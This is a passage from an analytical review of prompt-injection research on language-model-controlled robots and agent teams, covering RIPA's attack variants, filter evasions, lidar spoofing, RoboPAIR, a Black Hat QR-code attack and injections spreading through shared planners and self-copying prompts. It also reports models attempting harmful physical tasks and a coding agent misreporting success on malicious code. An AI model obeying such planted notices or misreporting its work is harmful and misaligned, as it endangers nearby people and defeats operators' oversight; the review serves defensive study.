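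Dorzhiev ran each variant 100 times on each of five models, with random sampling turned off. Without an attack, all five sent the robot to zone A every time.

| Model | Parameters | Open override | Imitated system message | Imitated template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3n-E4B | about 4 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 7 billion | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 billion | 0% | 100% | 100% |
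| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion (about 13 billion active at a time) | 99% | 93% | 61% |

Dorzhiev suggests that Qwen and the smaller Llama learned in training to resist familiar override phrases, but not the same request in another format. This explanation is plausible, but RIPA doesn't test it. A robot maker who tested either model with only the plainest attack would wrongly conclude that the planner was safe.

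### Model size and sample size

RIPA's results show no consistent relationship between model size and vulnerability. The larger of the two Llama models was easier to hijack than the smaller, but the smallest model tested did as badly as the 70-billion-parameter one, and the largest did slightly better. RIPA tests only one model of each size, and the models also differ in their training and, in DeepSeek's case, in who hosts them. Dorzhiev acknowledges this and concludes only that size doesn't guarantee robustness, but later writes that vulnerability "does not diminish with model scale", which five models can't establish.

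The 100 runs also repeated a single wording for each variant. A score of 100 out of 100 therefore means that the planner responded consistently to one text, and it might respond differently to signs with other wording. The 0% scores have the same limitation.

The large sample did make a difference for DeepSeek. The third variant appeared to work every time in five runs, but it worked 61% of the time in 100 runs. At a true rate of 61%, five runs would all succeed about 8% of the time (0.61⁵ ≈ 0.08). The 61% also needs correcting, because 15 of the 39 failures were replies that arrived too late. Without those, the rate is 61 of 85, or 72%.

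For the speech test, Dorzhiev generated each variant once in a synthetic voice, transcribed it once, and gave DeepSeek the same transcript 30 times. The first two variants succeeded in all 30 runs and the third in 29. The third variant's transcript had a word error rate of 92%, yet it succeeded more often than the clean text had. Small differences in format seem to matter a good deal, so one transcript per variant is a weak basis for a success rate. The test also used a computer audio file instead of sound played aloud in a room. In Liu and colleagues' physical tests of voice agents, moving the source to the side of the microphone cut the success rate by more than half.

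The camera test used five computer-generated images, not photographs of real signs. The text reader transcribed the wording of all five correctly, even though one was blurred.

### When the operator's order is separate

RIPA's design made the attack easier. The robot took its destination from the label, so the planner received the genuine order and the hostile addition as a single text. A warehouse robot would more often get its order from a dispatcher, and its planner could compare that order with anything written on a box.

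Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) tested that arrangement in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*. They photographed a real robot's workspace, which was a table with plastic fruit and vegetables, three coloured baskets and a printed note. Each of three models received a photograph and a typed command, such as one to put a fruit in the blue basket, and returned a plan. The robot arm didn't carry out the plans.

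Across 1,800 attack trials per model, the notes succeeded 27.0% of the time with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. Most of RIPA's rates are far higher. The separate order probably explains part of the difference, but the models and the task also differed.

Notes that looked like ordinary labels never worked. Notes written as if they had the authority of an operator, a system or a safety rule worked 57% to 80% of the time on GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the command. Notes with a new sorting rule worked only when the operator's command had already stated one. An operator who explains the task more fully may therefore give an attacker a rule to replace.

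Samarakoon and colleagues break the success rate into two parts:

success rate ≈ P(the model mentions the note) × P(it complies, given that it mentions the note).

GPT-4o mentioned the notes 35.1% of the time and deferred to them in 76.7% of those cases, or about 27% of the time overall. Gemini mentioned them more often (52.1%) but deferred to them less (56.4%), so it was about as vulnerable, at 29% overall. Qwen was low on both measures, at 24% and 21%. Hiding text from the camera reduces the first rate, while better training or instructions reduce the second. The researchers identified mentions by searching each model's explanation for keywords, so a model that read a note and silently disregarded it would count as not having mentioned it.

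### False range readings

RIPA's third channel uses the TurtleBot3's lidar, a laser scanner that measures the distance to obstacles in 360 directions. The attacker supplies no words through this channel. One program groups the readings into eight sectors and writes a short description of how close the nearest obstacle is in each. Another inserts the description into the planner's system prompt, the standing instructions that normally come from the designer.

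The attacker is another program on the robot's network that publishes false scans ten times a second. The planner turned left when the scans showed an obstacle ahead. It stopped when they showed obstacles on every side, and also when they showed a clear path ahead but obstacles in the other seven sectors. In all 90 runs, DeepSeek, the only model in this test, made the movement the attack was designed to cause.

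Dorzhiev concedes that such a program could also command the motors directly, because the unsecured network would accept its movement commands too. But the indirect route is harder to detect. A monitor that allows only movements chosen by the planner would allow the resulting movements, and the logs would show a robot stopping appropriately for an obstacle. This makes the attack worth studying, but it gives the attacker no new access.

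Most of this test is better described as sensor spoofing than as prompt injection. Stopping is the right response to obstacles on every side, and an ordinary avoidance program without a language model would do the same. Dorzhiev calls the 100% rate expected and uses the term "context poisoning". The planner's decision was questionable only in the case with a clear path ahead. Hiding a real obstacle so that the robot drives into it would be more dangerous, but RIPA did not test this. The simulated lidar wasn't supplying live data, so there were no genuine scans to contradict the false ones.

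ROS 2's optional security features, which RIPA left off, would stop an unauthorised program from publishing scans. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2026) points out that these features authenticate sensor data only once a program publishes it, so data an attacker altered before then still passes as genuine. It proposes having a trusted component at the sensor sign each reading, along with a counter that exposes replays.

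Tests on a physical robot provide stronger evidence that bad sensor data can lead a planner to make dangerous choices. Antipov (2026), in *Одно мутное пятно на камере — и робот с ИИ хватается за нож*, reports on RoboSpoof, a test of five current models including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model controlled a two-armed robot and received orders it should have refused. The models attempted the harmful task in 81 of 300 trials with clear camera images, 263 with blurred images, and 291 with images altered to make dangerous objects look harmless.

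The spoken or written order stayed the same, so a filter for hostile text would have detected nothing new. Huang and colleagues list blurring among the attacks on a robot's perception, but a dirty lens could have the same effect without an attacker. The containers were empty and another model evaluated the attempts, so the rates measure bad decisions, not injuries. The researchers recommend that a robot stop when it can't see well enough, even if the user insists. That seems right when the robot is handling a knife or a bottle of bleach, but a robot that stopped for every smudge would be useless in a dusty warehouse.

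### Filtering what the planner reads

*RIPA* also tests a two-stage filter for text from the camera and microphone. The first stage uses fixed rules to look for phrases and formatting typical of injection, and blocks any message that names both zones. Text that matches no rule goes straight to the planner. Text that is flagged but not blocked goes to the second stage, where a small language model classifies it as safe or malicious. If this stage fails, the filter blocks the message.

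The filter cut the average success rate of the three original variants from 83.5% to zero, but this is the least informative result because the filter's rules already covered those patterns. Dorzhiev then ran 19 disguised attacks 30 times each, with Llama-3.3-70B as the planner. The robot went to the wrong zone in 58 of the 570 trials, or 10.2%.

All 58 successes came from two disguises, which worked in 30 and 28 of their 30 trials. The 10.2% success rate therefore depends on how many ineffective disguises Dorzhiev included, and an attacker who knew either of the effective ones could succeed nearly every time. The filter missed five of the 19 disguises, including these two, but the planner didn't follow the other three, so they caused no wrong movements.

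In every successful attack, the first stage had cleared the text, so the second stage never examined it. Sending all text to the second stage might catch more attacks, but each order would take longer, and an attacker might fool the judging model too.

The filter blocked none of 20 harmless commands. If p is the true rate of false alarms, the chance of seeing none in 20 is (1 − p)²⁰. The upper end of the usual 95% confidence interval is the value of p that makes this chance 2.5%:

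(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.025, so p = 1 − 0.025^(1/20) ≈ 0.17.

A filter that blocks about one ordinary command in six could therefore have produced this result. On a site that gives its robots 200 orders a day, such a filter would wrongly block more than 30.

The 20 commands also named only one zone each, so they couldn't trigger the rule against naming both. That rule stopped a whole group of disguises that had got past a simpler version of the filter. It suits a task with two destinations where a label should mention only one. In a warehouse, a normal order to take a box from bay 2 to bay 7 names two places, so the filter would need another rule and its success rate might be quite different.

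Samarakoon and colleagues compared three other defences on their photographs:

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Instruction to ignore text in the scene | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Second call to the same model to check the plan | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Covering all text in the image | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Covering the text worked every time, and it didn't interfere with the task because sorting fruit requires no reading. However, a robot looking for bay 2 needs to read. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2026) make the same objection in *CHAI*. Their attack used textual signs against robots and other embodied agents and succeeded up to 92% of the time, but they don't recommend simply filtering text out, because such agents have to read stop signs. They also note that it is hard to tell which signs are legitimate.

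A second check of the plan is probably the best of these options for a robot that has to read. The check compared the plan with the operator's original command, without access to the first conversation. But it still received the image, and some notes written as if by someone in authority misled it too. A checker that received only the command and the plan would avoid this, but couldn't tell whether the plan fitted the scene.

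### RoboPAIR and later tests of harmful orders

RIPA contrasts its attack with RoboPAIR (2024), the best-known earlier attack on robots controlled by language models. Alexander Robey and colleagues built RoboPAIR to write and refine jailbreak prompts automatically. Penn ASSET reports that it subverted all three targets. The researchers had the full code for Dolphins, a self-driving model, and part of the code for the Jackal, a wheeled robot. With Unitree's Go2, they could only send prompts and read the replies. The three manufacturers didn't respond to requests for comment.

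RoboPAIR had a 100% success rate, but Dorzhiev criticises it for using only five trials per condition. Five successes out of five are compatible with a true rate as low as 48%, by the same calculation as for the filter. However, RoboPAIR succeeded on many tasks, and those results together make such a low rate unlikely.

RoboPAIR, like BadRobot, tests whether someone authorized to give a robot orders can persuade it to do something it should refuse, while RIPA tests whether words from someone without that authority can redirect a robot on a harmless trip. Safety training is unlikely to make a model refuse to drive to zone B, so a planner that resisted every RoboPAIR attack could still fail RIPA.

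More recent tests suggest that an attacker may not need a jailbreak. 爱范儿's *GPT-6 伤人实测曝光* (2026) describes RoboHarm, in which the evaluator Robocurve gave plainly harmful requests to models controlling a physical two-armed robot. GPT-6 Astra attempted the task in 97% of 100 trials and Claude Fable 5.1 in 80%. Both models were also tested in RoboSpoof, where all five models together made only 81 attempts with clear images. At their RoboHarm rates, these two alone would have made about 106 if the trials were evenly divided. Such results evidently depend heavily on which tasks the testers choose and how they word them.

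RIPA's models were all open, four of them were small or old by late 2026, and none had the extra safety filters that a commercial service might add. They also worked only from text. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five current Claude models in six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved well when the situation was described in text, but did much worse when they controlled a simulated robot in it. Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations, with no attacker involved. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so the rates don't carry over to ordinary use. Still, a planner that passes a text-only injection test could well do worse once it has a camera and a body to control.

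### The Go2 demonstration at Black Hat

The nearest equivalent to RIPA on a physical robot is "kinetic prompt injection", which a team called BT6 demonstrated on a Go2 at Black Hat in August 2026. According to Antipov, the team used the robot with Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 and 2.0 models, and reached the planner only through the robot's standard camera and microphone. In one test, speech near the robot became part of the planner's context and made the robot behave more aggressively. In another, a QR code carried an order to run up to a person and jump.

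This press account gives no trial counts, so there is no success rate to compare with RIPA's. Its headline says the robot attacked a person, but the article reports only that the robot behaved aggressively and that its behaviour changed noticeably after it read the code. It is unclear whether the robot touched anyone. The Go2 originally came with ChatGPT, so BT6 presumably connected the Gemini models itself, and a Go2 as sold might react differently. But Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes the newer model as publicly available to developers and able to call any function they define, so other people can build similar robots.

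A QR code gives an attacker an advantage over a written sign because people nearby can't read the code. A defence that covers text in the image might also leave the code visible. If the robot needs codes only to identify parcels, a program can decode them and reject anything that isn't a parcel number before the planner receives it.

Antipov lists three kinds of failure that BT6 distinguishes. The robot may move against its task or safety rules, take commands from the attacker's context instead of from the operator, or ignore, delay or reinterpret later commands because of earlier input. The last is probably the most serious for people nearby, since a shouted order to stop might not work. RIPA couldn't detect this failure because each of its runs ended with a single movement.

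In the Go2's firmware, BT6 also found a skill for attacking people and a command that turns off obstacle avoidance. Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* argues for safety layers that don't depend on the AI being right, such as protected zones around people. Obstacle avoidance would be one such layer, unless the planner can turn it off. The maker would have to prevent that, for example by requiring an engineer to turn a key on the robot before the command works.

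## Prompt injection that spreads between robots sharing one planner

RIPA and the Black Hat demonstration each involved a single robot with its own planner. A warehouse could instead use one planner to receive reports from a whole team of robots and decide what each should do next. This makes it easier to divide the work, but it also means that a sign read by one robot becomes part of the text the model uses to write every other robot's orders. In August 2026, Nagaraja and colleagues published a test of this arrangement, using simulated robots in a kitchen.

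### How the shared planner works

The robots ran on LLaMAR, a planning system for teams of household robots. *LLaMAR* (Nayak, Orozco and colleagues, 2024) describes four modules, each a language model. One breaks the task into subtasks, one chooses every robot's next action, one suggests corrections after a failure, and one judges which subtasks are finished. The version of the code that Nagaraja and colleagues used leaves out the corrections.

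The action module calls the model once per step for the whole team. Its prompt lists, in a fixed order, what each robot can see and has just done. It also includes the assigned task, the current subtasks and a written memory that the robots share. The reply contains one action per robot, in the same order. Another program matches each action to a command the simulator accepts.

In most of the team tests, the attack was a false safety notice that gave a reason to break a mug and an egg. Because LLaMAR can't read signs, Nagaraja and colleagues added the notice directly to a robot's list of observations, as if the robot's camera had read it in the kitchen. They rightly call their success rates an upper bound, since a real camera would sometimes miss or misread a notice. The attacker in this scenario can see the kitchen and knows the robots' names, but knows nothing about how the prompt is written.

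The robots had 30 steps to put bread, lettuce and a tomato in the fridge. The test used GPT-4o-mini, an inexpensive model from 2024, because OpenAI had withdrawn the models LLaMAR originally used.

### What the study measured

The study had 252 runs, usually five per condition. Three of its measures matter most for a fleet:

- **Adversarial completion** is the share of items on the attacker's list that the robots completed, which the study calls the attack success rate. Two objects and five runs make ten items, so a rate of 0.90 means that the robots broke nine of the ten objects.
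- **Task completion** is the share of runs in which all the food reached the fridge. A separate program checks this against the simulator's own records, so an injected model can't raise the score by wrongly declaring the job done.
- **Spread** is the share of runs in which a robot performed at least one harmful action although its own observations contained no hostile text.

Nagaraja and colleagues first tried five kinds of hostile text on a single robot. A false safety notice and text formatted like robot commands worked best. With each, the robot completed 65% of the attacker's items, compared with 35% for a plain request. A false report of a fridge fault rarely produced the requested action, but no food reached the fridge in any of the ten runs that used it.

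Longer sequences were harder to inject. When the hostile text arrived through the robot's observations, completion averaged 63% for the two breakages but only 15% for a goal with four dependent steps. Nagaraja and colleagues say this is because only the action module receives the observations, so no subtask keeps the sequence going. But they later report that the subtask module generated harmful subtasks from hostile observations, and LLaMAR's published prompts also give that module the observations. The cause of the drop is therefore unclear.

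The team tests used the false notice, partly because a robot that followed it usually went back to its proper work afterwards, which made any effect on its teammates easier to see. The results on spread therefore come from one of the strongest attacks in the study, and a cruder one might spread less.

### The spread went one way

| Robots | Robot with the notice | Runs with spread to clean robots | Runs with the task completed |
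|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | – | 2 of 5 |
| 2 | First | Second robot: 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| 2 | Second | First robot: 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 3 | None | – | 2 of 5 |
| 3 | First | Second robot: 3 of 5; third robot: 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| 3 | Last | First and second robots: 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

The second robot performed a harmful action in every run when only the first had the notice, but the first never did when only the second had it. The results for three robots followed the same pattern. Nagaraja and colleagues didn't test a notice on the middle robot, but they predict that it would affect the third robot and not the first.

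The notice entered the first robot's observations, and at the next step the model processed it along with everything else observed in the kitchen. The model then generated an ordinary action for the first robot, such as fetching the bread, and an order for the second robot to break the mug. The planner thus acted as a confused deputy with authority over the whole team. The robots never sent each other a message, and the second robot received the order from the planner it was supposed to obey, so a check on the sender would have found nothing wrong.

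Nagaraja and colleagues attribute the one-way pattern to the order of the prompt. They argue that the model reads the first robot's notice before it writes the second robot's action, but writes the first robot's action before it reads a notice on the second.

The second half of this explanation is doubtful, because a language model of this kind has the whole prompt available before it writes anything. In the format that Nayak and colleagues published, the prompt contains every robot's observations, and the reply gives an entry for the shared memory, some reasoning and a list of current subtasks before it names an action for any robot. The model could therefore use a notice on the second robot when choosing the first robot's action, but in these runs it never did.

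The model may tend to give extra jobs to robots later in the list, which would explain all the results in the table. When both robots had the notice in their observations, the second averaged 7.2 harmful actions per run and the first 2.4. The robots' positions might also have contributed, since the planner takes their distance from objects into account.

An experimenter could separate these explanations by changing the order in which the model writes the actions while keeping the observations in the same order, and then by swapping the robots' starting positions. If the cause is a tendency of GPT-4o-mini, another model may behave differently, so a fleet could not rely on the order of its prompt for defence.

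### Why the clean robot did the damage

When the notice was on the first robot, it averaged 0.6 harmful actions per run, while its clean teammate averaged 2.0 and usually started earlier. The first robot also averaged 23.6 actions on the food task, up from 16.6 without an attack, so an observer would probably have suspected the clean teammate.

Nagaraja and colleagues call this delegation. A shared planner divides jobs among robots, and the model treated the notice as one more job. It kept the first robot on the food task and gave the breaking task to the second. The model did not divide the work this way when the notice was on the second robot. That robot averaged 6.6 harmful actions, the first had none, and the team never finished the food task.

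Across the six team conditions with hostile text, 13 of 30 runs (43%) achieved the attacker's goal and also completed the assigned task. This happened partly because the two jobs could go on in parallel, and partly because robots that broke something went back to the food afterwards, as the planner was still producing ordinary subtasks. An operator who checked only whether the food was in the fridge would have seen nothing wrong with any of these 13 runs.

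The figure also depends on what the attacker wanted. The food task needed neither the mug nor the egg, so breaking them did not interfere with it. In an earlier test, a single robot had to put a mug in the fridge, and in 19 of 20 runs it broke the mug before trying to place it, which made the task impossible. An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed would have to damage only objects that the assigned task doesn't need.

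Nagaraja and colleagues compare the 43% with a rate of 12.5% for single robots and partly credit teamwork for the difference. But the single-robot figure includes attacks that almost always stopped the food task, as well as the harder four-step goal. In the closest comparison, a single robot with the same goal and the same notice in its observations finished the food task in two of five runs (40%), while teams achieved both goals in 12 of 25 equivalent runs (48%). These rates are too similar to show that working in a team makes achieving both goals more likely.

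The attacker's half of these double successes is also loosely defined. With the notice on the first of two robots, all five runs count as successes for the attacker, but the robots broke only eight of the ten objects, so two of the runs must each have left one object intact.

### A separate call for each robot

The obvious fix is to stop giving the model one robot's observations when it chooses another robot's action. Nagaraja and colleagues changed the action module to call the model separately for each robot, with only that robot's observations in the prompt. The robots still shared the assigned task, subtasks and memory. The researchers then attached the notice to the first of two robots again.

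| Measure | One shared call | Separate calls |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with spread to the second robot | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Harmful actions per run, first robot | 0.8 | 4.4 |
| Harmful actions per run, second robot | 3.4 | 0 |
| Adversarial completion | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Runs with the task completed | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Separate planner calls stopped the spread, and in five more runs with three robots, neither of the robots without the notice did any harm. But the first robot still had the notice in its prompt and now did the breaking itself. Nagaraja and colleagues describe the remaining 0.50 as irreducible under this defence. A single robot with the same notice had completed 0.70 of the attacker's items, so separate calls seem to reduce an attack on a team to an attack on one robot. When both robots had the notice, the second did harm in every run despite the separate calls.

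In three of the five runs, the subtask module, which still read every robot's observations, put harmful subtasks on the shared list. These subtasks reached the second robot's prompt, but the model never followed them, apparently because they contradicted the assigned task in the same prompt.

The shared memory still left a path for injections to spread between robots. In one of five runs of a further test, a clean robot performed a harmful action despite the separate calls. Giving each robot its own memory might close that path, but Nagaraja and colleagues didn't test this.

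### How much can five runs show?

The main results on spread come from about 50 of the 252 runs, divided into groups of five. As with RoboPAIR's five trials, a result of five out of five is compatible with any true rate from about 48% up, and zero out of five with any rate up to about 52%.

These ranges overlap slightly, but the difference between the two directions is still convincing. If it made no difference which robot had the notice, the chance that all five affected runs out of ten would be in the same direction is 1 in 126, or about 0.008. Two robots sharing this planner very probably affect each other unequally, but the size of the difference is much less certain.

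The evidence for separate calls is weaker when taken alone. Three of the ten runs in that comparison showed spread, and all three used the shared call. If the type of call made no difference, the chance of a split at least this lopsided in either direction would be

p = 2 × (5/10 × 4/9 × 3/8) = 1/6 ≈ 0.17.

Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05 before they rule out chance. Ten runs of each type with the same rates would have given about 0.01, and simulated runs take fairly little effort.

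In an earlier phase of the study, Nagaraja and colleagues had also tested two robots with a shared call and a notice on the first, and found spread in all five runs, compared with 60% in the later phase. They attribute the difference to ordinary variation, which is reasonable, since a gap that large between two groups of five would arise by chance nearly half the time. Combining the phases gives spread in 8 of 10 runs with a shared call and 0 of 5 with separate calls, which lowers p to about 0.007, assuming nothing else changed between the phases. Together with the fact that separate calls removed the notice from the second robot's prompt, this is good evidence that the defence reduces spread, though a true rate of one run in five or even one in three with separate calls could easily have produced no cases in five.

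Some of the smaller findings fail the same test. Nagaraja and colleagues write that each robot's risk falls as the team grows, from 100% with two robots to 60% with three, but the repeat with two robots also gave 60%. They also report that a team of three completed more tasks with a notice on its last robot (4 of 5) than with no attack (2 of 5), a difference with a p-value of about 0.5. They suggest that the other robots noticed a struggling teammate and worked harder, but the robots could not have done this separately because one model chose all their actions.

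The study also contains a reporting error. It lists the first robot as doing harm in 50% of the runs in which both robots had the hostile text, but 50% is impossible with five runs. The error doesn't affect the comparisons above, but it is a reason to want the raw logs.

### The design advice and its costs

Nagaraja and colleagues recommend keeping each robot's inputs separate. This is slower and more expensive, because the version of LLaMAR they tested makes three model calls per step regardless of team size, while separate calls for N robots bring the total to N + 2. A team of ten would need 12 calls per step, although each action prompt would be shorter and the calls for different robots could run at the same time.

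Separate calls also make coordination harder. Nayak and colleagues found that LLaMAR's robots sometimes blocked each other even with a shared prompt, for instance when several tried to put things on the same sofa. A model that doesn't receive the other robots' observations is less likely to prevent this. The attacked team finished slightly fewer tasks with separate calls, but five runs per group are too few to show that separate calls reduce performance. The study reports no runs with separate calls and no attack, so the defence's effect on normal operation is unknown.

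In the original tests of LLaMAR, it completed 66% of household tasks with two robots, while CoELA, which gives each robot its own model, completed 25%. Most of LLaMAR's advantage seems to come from its checking and correcting rather than from central planning, because four simpler systems that also planned centrally completed only 11% to 34%. A designer might be able to keep the checking and correcting while separating the robots' inputs, and so lose less performance than the 41-point gap between LLaMAR and CoELA.

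The advice on shared memory is harder to follow. Giving each robot a private memory would stop hostile text from spreading that way, but a robot that found the tomato couldn't tell the rest where it was. Nagaraja and colleagues call selective filtering of the memory an open problem. A partial answer might be to let robots share only fixed types of fact, such as an object, its location and which robot saw it. Such a record would have no field for an instruction, or for a useful warning that nobody had planned for. There is little research to guide the choice. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* found that only two of the 58 attack records it collected directly covered a robot's context and memory.

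Protecting the assigned task from changes by any other part of the prompt is easy and seems clearly worthwhile, since the task appears to have kept the second robot on course when its subtasks turned harmful. This protection would not help if the attacker had tampered with the task itself. Nagaraja and colleagues also advise ending a robot's session as soon as its task is complete. A warehouse robot would usually start another job straight away, so the equivalent would be to clear old notes before each new task, though the robot might then lose information it needs.

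The advice to put robots that handle untrusted input last in the prompt is the least convincing. In ten runs across both team sizes, a notice on the last robot never affected an earlier one, but the true rate could still be as high as about 31%. The order might also have a different effect on another model. In a mixed fleet, nearly every robot reads signs and labels that strangers could have placed, so there may be no trusted robots to put first.

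### Watching delegated work

No defence in the study stopped every attack, so Nagaraja and colleagues also propose monitoring at three levels, but they haven't built or tested any of it.

The simplest monitor would flag physical actions that the assigned task doesn't require, such as breaking a mug when the robot was told to put food in the fridge. This would have caught the harmful actions in the kitchen, but it would miss a trip to the wrong bay unless it could check which bay the dispatcher had chosen.

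An action monitor would also usually flag the wrong robot, because when the first robot reads a notice, the alarm goes off for the second. A technician might take the second robot out of service, search its software and find nothing, while the first kept reading the notice. The planner would then presumably assign the breaking task to a third robot or to the first. Nagaraja and colleagues therefore want a monitor to trace each piece of delegated work back to the input that introduced it.

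An injected command is hard to trace when several robots share one model call, because the model produces all the actions in one reply and leaves no reliable record of which observation led to which action. An operator could rerun a suspicious call several times, removing a different robot's observations each time. If the order to break the mug disappears only when the first robot's observations are missing, those observations are the likely source. This would be too slow while a robot is moving but useful after an incident. Tracing is easier with separate calls, because the injected text could have come from fewer places.

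The third level is reading the model's written reasoning. In four of the five runs that tested the shared memory, the clean robot's reasoning mentioned a hazard that its own observations did not contain. In the one run that ended in harm, this began 20 steps before the harmful action, early enough to step in. In the others, the robot did its normal work but gave an odd reason for it.

This sign is promising but could cause many false alarms. Robots share a memory so that one can act on what another has seen, and a forklift that slows down for a spill reported by a cleaning robot would look just as suspicious. A monitor would need to know who reported the hazard and whether another sensor confirmed it. The written reasoning may also leave out what influenced the model, so a normal-looking explanation would not prove that the robot was unaffected.

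### Has anyone repeated the study?

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on a 2026 model, on physical robots or on another planner that puts the whole team in one prompt. All the results on injections spreading through a shared planner call therefore come from one model in one simulated kitchen with at most three robots. A newer model might be better at recognising that a notice has no authority, or better at delegating the injected task to other robots.

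Nagaraja and colleagues believe theirs is the first systematic study of prompt injection in a multi-robot system. Their claim holds for robots that share a prompt, but *Propagating Unsafe Actions in LLM Controlled Multi-Robot Collaboration via Single Robot Compromise* had already shown in May 2026 that unsafe instructions can spread between simulated robots that have separate models and exchange messages. Its tests included a more recent model, GPT-5.1, and it left centralised planning for future work.

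The kitchen runs show that an injection can pass from robot to robot through the shared planner's prompt. The nearest later test, in *When Coordination Becomes a Threat* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), used GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o and Qwen3 in a different simulator. Huang, Liu and colleagues left out the fully centralised design because its robots don't talk to one another, so they saw no natural path between robots.

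They did test a halfway design, in which each robot has its own model but a central planner revises everyone's orders after receiving input from the robots. In one task, six robot dogs and three small drones patrolled a warehouse, and the attacker controlled one of the nine. With GPT-4o and safety rules in the prompts, an average of 0.6 of the other eight robots made an unsafe movement. Without the rules, the average rose to 6. With GPT-3.5-Turbo and the rules in place, it was 4.6. Overall, unsafe actions spread less in this design than in the two in which robots messaged each other directly.

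These results support the idea that a central planner can turn one robot's report into harmful orders for others. The experiments didn't test whether prompt order matters or whether separate calls help, and the attacker had far more control than someone who puts up a notice. The results also suggest a simple experiment for LLaMAR, adding explicit safety rules to the shared prompt and measuring how much of the spread remains.

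## Prompt injection between separate AI agents

The robots in the simulated kitchen shared one model, so a notice one robot read could affect its teammate without a message between them. In a mixed fleet, each maker's robots would more likely have their own model and coordinate by exchanging messages. A hostile instruction can then spread only if one robot passes it on and the next robot's model follows it.

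Most of the evidence comes from software agents, which are language models with tools such as a web browser, a database or a program that runs code. Developers combine them into teams in which, for example, one agent reads documents and another writes a summary. Attack success rates don't transfer directly to robots, because the tools and tasks are different. But injected instructions probably spread between robots in the same ways, since a robot's planner is also a language model.

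### An instruction that copies itself

Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, tested whether hostile text could spread through a team of AI agents like a computer virus. The attacker hides the text in an email, PDF or web page that the first agent will read. If the attack works, that agent abandons its own task, follows the attacker's instructions and copies the text into its output. The next agent reads the output, and the process repeats.

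The agents worked in sequence, with the first reading the document and the others planning, summarising, editing or writing. Lee and Tiwari paired 120 user requests with three kinds of attack to make 360 cases, which they ran on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. They also tested data theft, which needed at least three agents to cooperate. For comparison, they used a version of each attack that passed an instruction to the second agent but didn't copy itself.

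When every agent received the team's full message history, having the injected prompt copy itself raised the attack's success rate by about 14% with GPT-4o and roughly tripled it with GPT-3.5. When agents received only part of the history, the self-copying prompt succeeded about 20% less often, because a single agent that failed to pass it on stopped the attack. A prompt that didn't copy itself seldom got past two agents. In data theft attacks on larger teams with full history, however, the non-copying prompt did about 8% better, probably because the agents had less to do correctly.

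Overall, the attacks succeeded more often on GPT-4o, the stronger model, than on GPT-3.5. GPT-4o ignored the hostile text more often, but when it followed the text, it copied the text more accurately and carried out the attacker's task more reliably.

In a second experiment, 10 to 50 simulated townspeople talked in random pairs, and one of them started out infected. The text reached everyone in 4.7 turns in a town of 10 and about 10.7 turns in a town of 50. Lee and Tiwari describe the spread as more efficient in larger towns, but this is what simple doubling would produce. Each infected agent meets one other agent per turn, so the number infected can at most double, and infecting N agents takes at least

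log₂ N turns,

or 4 whole turns for 10 agents and 6 for 50. The larger town needn't have been any more susceptible.

The spread also depended on memory. Each agent recalled three memories at a time, chosen partly by how important a model had rated them. The hostile text lasted only when it also manipulated this rating. With GPT-4o, the manipulation raised the rating from an average of 1.9 out of 10 to 10. Without it, the infection died out after about three turns.

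Robots that send each other free text could also pass injected commands to one another, for example if a cleaning robot copies instructions from a sign into a hazard report. Sending each robot only the messages it needs should slow the spread of these commands, but some robots would then miss useful warnings.

Lee and Tiwari's own defence, which labels each message as coming from another agent, cut the attacks' success rate by only 5% when used alone. It stopped every attack when they combined it with a symbol that marks text written by agents. However, all the attacks were handwritten, and Lee and Tiwari had already found a way around the symbol on its own, so a determined attacker might also defeat the combination.

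### A false report that redirects a coordinator

An attack doesn't need to copy itself if it can influence the agent that assigns the work. In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) studied teams that decide after each step which agent should act next. In most of these teams, a coordinator decides using data, such as the contents of a web page, and status reports, such as whether a step failed, both of which arrive as text. The attacker's page or file imitates a status report, and the agent that reads it passes the fake report to the coordinator. The coordinator then responds as it would to a genuine problem, by giving another agent the job the attacker wants done.

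Triedman and colleagues tested three open-source toolkits with up to four models from OpenAI and Google, running each variant ten times. A hostile web page caused the team of agents to run a malicious program in 45% to 64% of runs, averaged over the models. Earlier kinds of prompt injection worked at most 1% of the time. The 45% to 64% averages may be too low, because the paper's rates for individual models average 49% to 77%.

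Triedman and colleagues distinguish the attack from prompt injection because it targets how the team coordinates. The attack still fits the usual definition of prompt injection, but the distinction is useful for testing because a team could fail even if every member resists familiar injections.

Refusals by individual agents didn't reliably protect the team either. In several runs, the coding agent recognised the program as malicious and wrote a warning beside it, but reported success to the coordinator, which then ordered it to run the program. Another team, asked only to describe a harmless file, also explored the folder, found a hostile file and ran it.

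A fleet's dispatcher also depends on status reports. If a robot reports a blocked aisle, the dispatcher has to change the plan, so an attacker who can insert a false report can influence where robots go without giving them orders. As a precaution, ordinary software on each robot can generate status codes from a fixed list. Words that a robot reads on a sign could then reach the dispatcher only as data. This would not help if the attacker fooled the sensor that the code relies on.

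### Why a colleague's report carries more weight

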